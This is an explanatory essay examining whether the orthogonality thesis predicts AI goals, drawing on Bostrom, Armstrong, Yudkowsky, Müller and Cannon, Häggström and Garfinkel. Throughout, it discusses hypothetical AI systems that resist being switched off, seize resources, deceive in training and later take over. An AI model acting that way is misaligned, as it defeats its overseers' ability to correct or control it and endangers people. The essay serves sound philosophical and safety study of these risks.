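# Does the orthogonality thesis tell us what goals AI systems will have?

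## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human might have no goal except making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and writers on the dangers of advanced AI have used it as a premise ever since. Some critics accept the premise, at least on some reading, but object to inferring from "a superintelligent machine could have harmful goals" that "the machines people build will probably have harmful goals".

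### Bostrom's claim and its target

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues to help achieve another goal. If someone saves money to buy a house, and wants the house only to be near their grandchildren, then saving money and buying the house are both instrumental goals.

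By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental intelligence is narrower than wisdom, and narrower than what many philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and a slight pain on Wednesday, he takes the agony. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a man could still plan superbly, and planning is all that the thesis concerns. (Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later asked whether the larger argument about AI risk sticks to this sense of the word.)

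The narrow definition of intelligence also lets Bostrom avoid many disputes in moral philosophy. He argues that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, so long as an agent could be excellent at finding means while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

Bostrom was arguing against the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a longer defence of the thesis, cites two people who held this belief. Kornai built on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent, simply by being one, must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. Waser held that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI would drift towards them from mild starting conditions. Bostrom concludes that "we cannot blithely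 assume" a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wise humans, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity.

The thesis also contradicts some pessimistic views. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article edited mainly by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents the thesis as opposed to all "inevitablist" claims, including the claim that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival. Yudkowsky wants to use the thesis as a premise for two conclusions: that people can build a nice AI, and that if they fail, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

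### Possibility, independence and likelihood

On the possibility reading, the thesis is that for nearly every combination of intelligence level and final goal, at least one possible agent has both. This can be true even if nobody ever builds such an agent.

One of the arguments Yudkowsky lists shows how little this claim requires. Programs of a million bits could specify 2^1,000,000 minds, so the statement "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument would work for any property. It supports the claim that a paperclip-maker is possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone would encounter one.

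The independence reading is about probabilities. It says that learning how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about its goals:

P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

Even if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it doesn't follow that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Tall people and short people can both like opera, for example, but height and liking opera are independent only if both groups like it equally often.

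Someone deciding whether to worry about a particular AI project needs a different quantity:

P(goal | how the system was built)

A statement about that quantity is a likelihood claim, and neither reading of the thesis implies one. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 possible final goals, of which 10 are safe for people. One method of building AI systems produces a system with a safe goal 95% of the time, with each of the 10 equally likely, and the remaining 5% is split evenly among the 990 unsafe goals. Another method picks from all 1,000 goals uniformly at random. Neither method's probabilities change with the system's level of intelligence.

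| | Process that favours safe goals | Process that picks uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each of the 10 safe goals | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of each of the 990 unsafe goals | about 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the system's goal is safe | 95% | 1% |

Under both processes, every goal has some chance of turning up at every level of intelligence, so the possibility reading holds in both columns. Independence also holds in both, because the percentages do not change with intelligence. But the chance of an unsafe goal is 5% in one column and 99% in the other. A person who knew only that the orthogonality thesis was true, on either reading, could not tell which process they were dealing with.

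The example also shows that the independence reading is incomplete unless it specifies a population of agents. Suppose weak systems come from the two processes in equal numbers, while nine in ten of the most capable systems come from the first, perhaps because the developers with the most money are also the most careful. Then 48% of the weak systems have safe goals, compared with about 86% of the strong ones. Intelligence is now a good predictor of goals overall, although it has no predictive value within either process. If the mixture were reversed, greater intelligence would be evidence of unsafe goals. Whether intelligence and goals are independent therefore depends on which agents we mean, such as every possible program or only the systems that companies will actually train.

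A pessimistic forecast comes from the assumption in the right-hand column, that building an AI resembles drawing a goal at random from a vast space with few safe ones in it. This is a counting argument, which infers what the system we build will probably be like from what most possible systems are like. It may have some merit, but it is a premise added to the orthogonality thesis. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses evolution as an example. A species that strives for its own extinction is possible, but nobody expects natural selection to produce one. The paper still argues that training by next-word prediction is dangerous, and it rightly treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

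### What the defenders claim for it

The thesis's main defenders say much of this themselves. Bostrom writes that each point on his graph represents a "logically possible" agent, and he warns in a footnote that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans. He is cautioning against the optimistic assumption that a benevolent superintelligence would be easy to build because one is possible. The same caution applies to pessimistic conclusions drawn only from what is possible.

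He also denies that the thesis makes a superintelligence's motives unpredictable, and offers three ways to predict them. Two of these rely on how the system was made, so they are in effect claims about which goals are likely. If the designers are competent enough to fix a system's goal, we can expect it to have the goal they chose. If the system is a digital copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

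His third way is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, because the same few things help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more computers and a reason to stop people switching it off. If the claim is right, it affects how much harm an unsafe goal would do. In the toy case, many of the 990 unsafe goals would lead to similar and dangerous conduct, but the share of systems that end up with one of them would still be 5% or 99%. The claim is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that critics find little support for any version of it strong enough to base an argument for catastrophe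 on.

Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants above all to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that storing or checking them would cripple the agent. He claims that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any other final goal. He does not argue that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent grows or changes.

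Armstrong argues that anyone who denies even the restricted version must claim that, for some goal, no training regime or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent that pursues it, and that a whole society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design one. This is a powerful argument that such agents could exist. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it for AI systems that people could really build. He also points out that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals in mind, and that the team will probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals". He concludes that the thesis's relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they cannot rely on intelligence to give an AI good goals.

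Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. If aliens offered to pay a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the necessary reasoning is feasible. The weak form says that some possible agent would do this reasoning without payment, because paperclips are its goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not have a twisted or inefficient design. The strong form would be false if, for example, the agent had to be less intelligent to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless.

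The strong form of the thesis concerns how hard it is for a mind to serve a goal, not how often minds with that goal will occur. A design can be workable even if no one ever chooses it or arrives at it by accident. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis doesn't cover whether a human researcher would want to build a paperclip-maker or a nice AI, and that it need not hold for every type of system. He bases the practical case for alignment research on a further claim, "implementation dependence", which is that the methods open to human developers are varied enough to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. This claim is closer to engineering, and to the issues on which Ben Garfinkel later criticised the standard argument, but it doesn't specify the proportion of each.

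It would not be reassuring if the thesis were false, either. According to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

Yudkowsky has kept to this position. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a given objective. It adds that any method of growing AIs will favour some preferences over others. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods favour strange and unintended preferences, but they base this on a separate argument that they say is unrelated to orthogonality.

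### The charge of equivocation

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, Sasha Cooper (2022) accuses AI-risk advocates in the movement of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they put forward a bold claim and retreat to a safe one when challenged. The safe claim is the possibility reading. Cooper thinks people slide from it to "there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly", which might be true but needs its own evidence, or even to independence and near-certain misalignment.

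Cooper blames this on Bostrom's and Armstrong's language and does not accuse them of intending it. The complaint has some basis, because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, and Bostrom himself speaks of "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Armstrong opens with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, to suggest that intellect and ethics vary separately. These examples are evidence about whether the two are independent in a real population, but the paper goes on to argue for a claim about which agents can exist.

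Another of Cooper's examples is weaker. Bostrom says in passing that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Cooper takes this to assert a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and motivation. But if simple goals are easier to build in at every level of intelligence, then goals are still independent of intelligence, even though some are more likely than others. Bostrom's remark is about which goals are likely, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

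Cooper ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said it implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The results conflict, and both are weak evidence. Respondents to the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication", as someone pointed out to Cooper. Early in the second, a commenter called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. Cooper estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis hold the independence reading.

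Cooper later added a few written examples, which are better evidence. In the clearest one, Robert Miles, who makes popular videos on AI safety, made the counting argument and put the burden of proof on optimists. He asked why anyone should believe "we will hit the target" without a specific reason to expect a draw from a tiny part of an enormous space.

In the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the possibility claim is the real thesis, and that experts who think alignment is hard rely on further arguments. Byrnes accepts something like statistical independence across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. But he thinks it much less likely that programmers will end up with a goal drawn uniformly at random, because they don't sample that space blindly. Cooper replied that the worry was about non-experts, who decide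 where to give money and which careers to pursue. One reader then said that, until reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

The ambiguity persisted after that exchange. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This argument counts against independence among evolved creatures, but it does not refute the existence claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is more careful. It fully concedes "logical orthogonality" and disputes an "empirical" version, which holds that arbitrary, petty goals would remain a plausible end point after realistic training, self-modification and competition.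 The post predicts instead that competition will favour systems that value intelligence itself, but it does not claim that such systems would be kind to people.

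## Müller and Cannon: does "intelligence" mean the same in both premises?

Cooper complained that the word "orthogonal" leads people to confuse two claims. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk like this:

1. Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
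2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning roughly a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we read them charitably. But they object that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses, which makes the argument invalid. In the same way, if every club has a treasurer and a golfer carries a club, it doesn't follow that the golfer carries something with a treasurer, because "club" has a different meaning in each premise.

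According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" in the singularity claim means general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest", which suggests a mind with the same abilities as ours to a greater degree. In the orthogonality thesis, the word has Bostrom's narrower sense of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals. General intelligence includes this skill, but even if skill at planning is compatible with any goal, its combination with the other human cognitive abilities might not be. Müller and Cannon therefore try using each sense throughout the argument, and conclude that it fails with both.

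### If both premises are about general intelligence

People can reflect on their goals, sometimes for moral reasons, and change them. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could do this, so a machine that surpasses humans at nearly everything should be able to do it too. They consider four possible objections, which are that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon find all four implausible because humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

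The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to each option. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can. It would also act on any new goals it adopted, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. It is less clear whether it would choose to reflect. It would often reconsider its instrumental goals, since picking good ones is part of being intelligent, but how often it would examine its final goals may depend on its design. Häggström defends the option that it would rarely or never revise its final goals after reflecting on them.

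His reason is that an agent needs some standard for deciding whether one goal is better than another. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. It hasn't switched yet, so it judges the switch by how many paperclips would result, and usually more would result if it went on wanting paperclips. The same reasoning applies to good goals. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it.

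The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maker couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than office supplies, and switch goals. Häggström answered that switching would prove its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. This reply is weak because it makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser never switches, and gives no reason to expect AIs with the unconditional goal rather than the conditional one. Häggström admits that his answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind.

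He does allow for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer it 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes other cases. In one, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Alice doesn't believe the promise because she knows that once she has been nice, the AI will have no reason to give her the reward. If the AI can visibly rewrite its goals so that it hates breaking its word, Alice will trust it, and it will do better even by its old goals.

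An AI has to be clever enough to see the advantage of such a change, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis fails in some environments, although almost any combination of intelligence and goal could still exist in at least one environment. They expect AIs in the most competitive environments to end up with nearly the same goals, the ones that best help them survive. But these changes of goal differ from the ones Müller and Cannon have in mind, because the AI never discovers that its old goal was bad.

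Müller and Cannon's best evidence is still the human case, since people do seem to change what they ultimately care about. Häggström thinks this is because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this view. He also suggests that AI systems may differ from us, because training may fix their goals separately from their ability to reason.

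Cannon invited criticism of the paper online, and one commenter explained many of the human cases more simply. Someone may give up chocolate after reading about its fat content, but only because they already wanted to be thin. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to weigh against them. Human reflection also hasn't led everyone to the same goals. Another commenter pointed out that people are generally intelligent and yet have pursued goals as different as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, reaching Nirvana and exterminating other races, often for many years.

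### If both premises are about instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon then ask whether purely instrumental intelligence could be dangerous enough to support the singularity claim. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, plays better than any human but is not a threat to anyone. A chess program is good at choosing moves, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, and it is unclear how it would come to take anything else into account.

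Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean the set of things an agent treats as relevant to a problem. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might decide that the safest plan is to kill everyone. To reason this way, it would have to go outside the frame of chess.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem is always roughly to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would need to be like the general to threaten humanity. But if it can rethink its problem that broadly, they see no reason why it would stop short of questioning its goals.

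But Müller and Cannon's general never questions her goal. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and asking whether the war is worth winning would take a different kind of reflection. The same is true of the adult in their other example, who lets a young child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult takes a wider view, but only to serve something they already wanted. Another adult could take an equally wide view and play to win, to teach the child that life is hard. Being able to consider everything that bears on a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to drop it.

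Müller and Cannon also list fourteen thoughts that a greatly improved AlphaGo, which they call AlphaGo+++, might have. On the standard picture, they say, four of these are accessible to it:

- It could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances.
- So would killing all humans.

The other ten are supposed to be inaccessible. They include "I am responsible for my actions", "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and the thought that stabbing the human would hurt them and should be avoided. Müller and Cannon think this division is arbitrary.

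Häggström replies that an "accessible" thought could be one that AlphaGo+++ can consider or one that it would accept. It could consider all fourteen thoughts, because humans can. Whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, and we don't count that as a limit on its intelligence. If AlphaGo+++ uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

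This answer relies on a contestable view about what moral words mean, but Dung has a reply that doesn't. He allows that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. Yet it could know all this without caring about it, and the orthogonality thesis concerns what it would want. Some of the thoughts supposedly inaccessible to a superintelligent Go player are also partly matters of fact, such as that stabbing people hurts them, and it would surely know those facts.

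A commenter in the online discussion offered a thought experiment that shows why the line need not be arbitrary. Suppose you learn that all the real people are in secret prisons and everyone around you is an unconscious simulation. If White wins a particular game of Go, the prisoners will go free. If Black wins, their captors will torture them forever. You would happily bribe the simulated person playing Black, and you would make sure that nobody stopped you from helping White. You would understand the idea that winning by superior play is more honourable, but you wouldn't act on it, because what you cared about would determine which ideas you acted on.

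### Relativism and moral motivation

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism about goals, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If that is true, reflecting on goals can't show that some are better, and the orthogonality thesis could hold even for general intelligence. But they say people who warn about AI would then have to admit that human extinction is bad only according to their own ethics, and that they couldn't even discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. They add that nobody has openly made or defended this assumption.

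Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective morality, but he argues about ethics almost every day. The thesis doesn't require relativism either. As Yudkowsky explains on Arbital, a paperclip-maker needn't have any opinion about which goals are justified. It works out which actions lead to more paperclips and takes them, so its behaviour wouldn't be evidence about whether kindness is better justified than making paperclips.

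The other assumption is that an AI could know its goals were wrong and still have no motivation to change them. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it, while Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon doubt that moral insight without motivation is possible, and they ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. That question misses the point, because a paperclip-maker that doesn't care about morality would still be motivated to make paperclips. They also say that someone who adds this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But an agent that understands morality and pursues something else is the kind of agent that defenders of the thesis think could exist.

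Häggström concedes that most of his case would fail if three things were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. If it did, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would stop making paperclips and do whatever morality required.

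Even a superintelligence that acted morally might not spare us. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, such a system might convert all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses this possibility and suggests keeping the Milky Way for ourselves as a compromise. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

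The views that make up the Tall Order are fairly popular among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may hold both views.

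Dung argues that even strong internalism offers less protection than it seems to. It is usually a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel the slightest urge to follow it, but they would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Häggström's three conditions would still rule out such a machine, because he stipulates that any sufficiently intelligent agent learns the moral truth and obeys it. But that is a much stronger assumption than the internalism many philosophers accept.

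### Capability, possibility and likelihood

Some philosophers define intelligence so that an agent with unreasonable goals doesn't count as intelligent. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that a definition can't change what a machine does. A machine that can build Dyson spheres (vast structures for capturing a star's energy) is dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

This doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon. Besides proposing a definition, they suggest that an AI able to escape human control would also be able to question its goals. That could be true, but Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas, without being superintelligent. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, perhaps catastrophic, if people design or use it badly, but they don't think superintelligence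 would be the cause.

It is harder to show that a reflective agent could keep any goal. Theorists have written down formulas for ideal agents, such as AIXI, that would pursue a fixed goal with superhuman skill if they had enough computing power. Müller and Cannon point out that such agents cannot revise their goals, so they don't test what reflection would do. Arbital acknowledges this gap for the simplest formulas, but cites later work, as of 2017, on idealised agents that reason about changing themselves and still keep whatever goal their designers chose. These agents would also need impractical amounts of computation. This work is decent evidence that such agents are possible in principle, but we can learn little from it about the systems people will build.

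In *Philosophy of AI* (2025), Müller still writes that AI has only instrumental intelligence, while general intelligence includes reflection on goals. He now separates working out which goals matter at the moment, such as food or shelter, from working out which goals one should pursue. The example of the general conflated the two. He also leaves open whether a nonliving system can have "real goals", meaning goals that have value for the system itself.

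Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument. An agent that can reflect on a goal might not change it, and a change might not be an improvement. When commenters pressed this point online, one of the authors said that the results of reflection would presumably not be random. A commenter answered that reflective AIs might then reliably conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Reflection could also change a goal too late. An AI might kill everyone in order to play better Go, and only decide millions of years later that Go wasn't important.

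Even if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, the argument shows only that an AI beyond human control could have a harmful goal. The loss of control may also be only a possibility, since one of the authors agreed online that the argument perhaps doesn't need the claim that superintelligent AI would definitely escape control. As in the earlier example of two ways of building AI, a harmful goal that is possible could be either unlikely or almost certain. Häggström concludes that the risk is real because nobody can be certain of the Tall Order, which leaves the probability of catastrophe above zero. He says he doesn't mean a tiny probability, but his reasons for thinking it larger come from outside this argument.

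Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore different from the complaint that the standard argument lacks probabilities. They doubt that a generally intelligent agent could have just any goal. Someone making the other complaint can grant that it could and still ask how likely a harmful goal is. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, comes closer to answering that question by suggesting that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, superintelligent systems might usually acquire moral abilities, even if they didn't have to. Dung again replies that having moral abilities is not the same as having moral goals.

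Häggström also reports a suggestion from Armstrong that allows reflection to matter. An AI's goals might shift as it reflects, until they become stable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could end up with almost any goals, and if the Tall Order is right, it could end up with only one set. There might also be a moderate number of stable sets, some much better for people than others. The set an AI reached would then depend on the goals it started with, so its developers would need to start it close to a good one.

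## Garfinkel: how building a system shapes its goals

Ben Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis but thinks we can learn little from it about the systems people will build, because the process of building a system shapes its goals. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, and has argued this mostly in talks and conversations. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told an effective altruism conference that the published arguments for an AI catastrophe were not decisive. In July 2020 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours released an interview in which he examined those arguments in detail. He also published slides and answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum.

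In the interview, Garfinkel defends the thesis against people who think a very smart machine would know better than to turn everyone into paperclips, but he objects to what people infer from it. In the forum discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he doesn't think the thesis or instrumental convergence is incorrect, but that they are "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk". He still considers AI safety a priority. In 2018 he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind, which he found surprisingly few.

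### Are goals and capabilities separate?

In 2018, Garfinkel described the standard disaster story, in which a machine suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, and then someone gives it a goal. In his example, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep, with a slot for inserting a goal. He inserts "maximize paperclip production", and the machine takes over the world's resources. Machine learning mostly works in the opposite order. Developers choose a goal, or some means of giving feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains.

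Garfinkel's slides use the term "process orthogonality" for the assumption that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes. This is a claim about how systems are built, so it could be false even if every combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

Whether it is false depends on what counts as a goal. Garfinkel uses a loose, behavioural definition: an agent has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as "trying to do X". He doubts there is a definite answer to what all of his cat's goals are, or which of them the cat pursues for their own sake. He then argues that many of the changes that produce an agent affect both its goals and its capabilities.

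Garfinkel's simplest example is a thermostat. The mechanism that turns on the heating when a room gets cold gives the thermostat both its goal and its whole ability to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the system earns more reward. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 this way. At first its moves were more or less random, and describing it as trying to win wouldn't have been useful. The adjustments that made it play well also made that description useful. Garfinkel thinks evolution worked similarly, and that we can't sort human genes neatly into "capability genes" and "goal genes".

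Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, fits this argument less well. A commenter pointed out that much of its strength came from general advances in computing, which would have been just as useful for other goals. Garfinkel agreed that some changes mostly affect either a system's goals or its capabilities. He wouldn't be surprised if adding a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code produced a program that tried to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but it might still be quite capable. The same commenter suggested that psychopaths show how much human values can vary without any obvious change in people's ability to get what they want.

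The minus sign example is a serious concession, because it is almost exactly what process orthogonality describes. Garfinkel's claim also depends partly on how he defines a goal. On his definition, it isn't useful to say that a system is trying to win if it can do nothing towards winning, so having a goal always requires some capability. The commenter preferred to say that Deep Blue's one final goal was always to win, and that only its instrumental goals changed as it improved. Garfinkel replied that the distinction between final and instrumental goals is fuzzy.

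How far engineers can develop a system's capabilities separately from its goals depends on its design. Some programs have a model of the world, a planner and a score to maximise as separate parts, so an engineer can replace the score and leave the rest alone. Process orthogonality is close to true of these programs. It is mostly false of programs that learn directly which action to take in each situation. Those programs often need less computation to run because they don't have to search through possible plans, but a policy that earns a high reward for one task may be useless for another.

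### The dust robot and the deadline

Suppose a company wants a robot that cleans houses, and its engineers reward the robot only for removing dust. This is a bad goal, since people also want their vases intact and their cats unharmed. A superintelligent robot with this goal might kill everyone, because people shed skin, which becomes dust. But Garfinkel thinks the engineers would notice their mistake long before the robot became superintelligent. They would see it misbehave in simulation, probably before it had learned to open a door.

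The engineers then need a better way to give the system a goal. They might train it on people's judgements of its behaviour, so that it learns preferences nobody could write down. Garfinkel points out that machine learning already produces behaviour too subtle to specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter. For some jobs, such as planning a city, any reward an engineer could write by hand would look inadequate even before training began. So a company can't build a useful house cleaner or city planner until it has solved at least part of the alignment problem, the problem of giving a system the goals its developers intend.

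Garfinkel concludes from this that progress on useful systems partly has to wait for progress on alignment, so the deadline for solving alignment isn't wholly external. People often imagine instead that one line of research makes AI more powerful while a separate one tries to make it safe, with disaster if AI becomes powerful before it is safe. On his view, how hard alignment is and how likely an accident is are separate questions. If alignment is very hard, we might go without robot cleaners for a long time rather than have an accident.

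A commenter replied that tying goals to the development process could make things worse, because people might know what goal they want a system to have but only have methods that produce other goals. Garfinkel accepted the point but wasn't very worried, because nobody has a reason to knowingly build a machine that will kill them. He also expected gradual progress, with countless training runs over several years and many chances to notice problems. He said the risk would be higher if one system improved suddenly.

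His argument is strongest for faults that make a product useless, because companies have to fix those before they can sell it. They have less reason to fix faults that customers don't notice, and a method could be good enough for a profitable house-cleaning robot but not for a system that could overpower its owners. In that case, researchers would again face something like a deadline to find a better method before anyone builds the more powerful system.

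### The aeroplane windows

In the interview, Garfinkel compares the counting argument to reasoning about aeroplane windows. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, and each can be open or closed, there are 2^100 possible arrangements, and only one has every window closed. Aeroplanes still fly with every window closed. The number of possible arrangements doesn't matter much, because the people who build aeroplanes don't choose among them at random.

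The chance that all 100 windows are closed depends heavily on the process. If each window is closed with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is p^100.

| Chance that each window is closed | Chance that all 100 are closed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 8 in 10^31 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

There are 2^100 possible arrangements in every row. Anyone who makes the counting argument is assuming that AI training resembles the top row, and needs to justify that assumption. But the middle row isn't reassuring either, because if a safe goal requires a hundred things to go right separately, a process that gets each one right 99% of the time will usually fail. Garfinkel's comparison works best if the things that make a goal safe tend to go right together, as windows tend to all be closed when one crew checks them before take-off. Developers also can't inspect an AI's goals as easily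 as the crew can see whether a window is open.

### Faults that nobody notices

An AI city planner might fail less visibly than a dust-obsessed robot, whose owner can see what goes wrong. If the planner learned from officials' ratings, and those ratings rewarded plans that look good in a presentation, the damage could take decades to show. By then the city might depend on the system. In another set of slides, *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Garfinkel describes a similar route to misalignment. Systems with simple goals are often easier to build than systems with nuanced ones, so people may deploy a system whose goal is too simple for the job. One of his examples is a policing algorithm whose only goal is accurate prediction, although its users also want it to avoid treating some groups unfairly. Detecting dramatic failures early wouldn't prevent an outcome that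 he says some researchers fear, a gradual slide into a world that neglects much of what people value.

A system could also behave well in training and badly later. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that no training environment can reproduce being the most powerful agent on Earth, so a system might seem perfectly aligned until it took over. Garfinkel answered that this kind of accident would happen only if methods that looked promising still produced murderous systems and people failed to notice until one existed. He doubts both conditions would hold. If a method tended to produce deceptive systems, he would expect to see some failed or harmless attempts at deception first.

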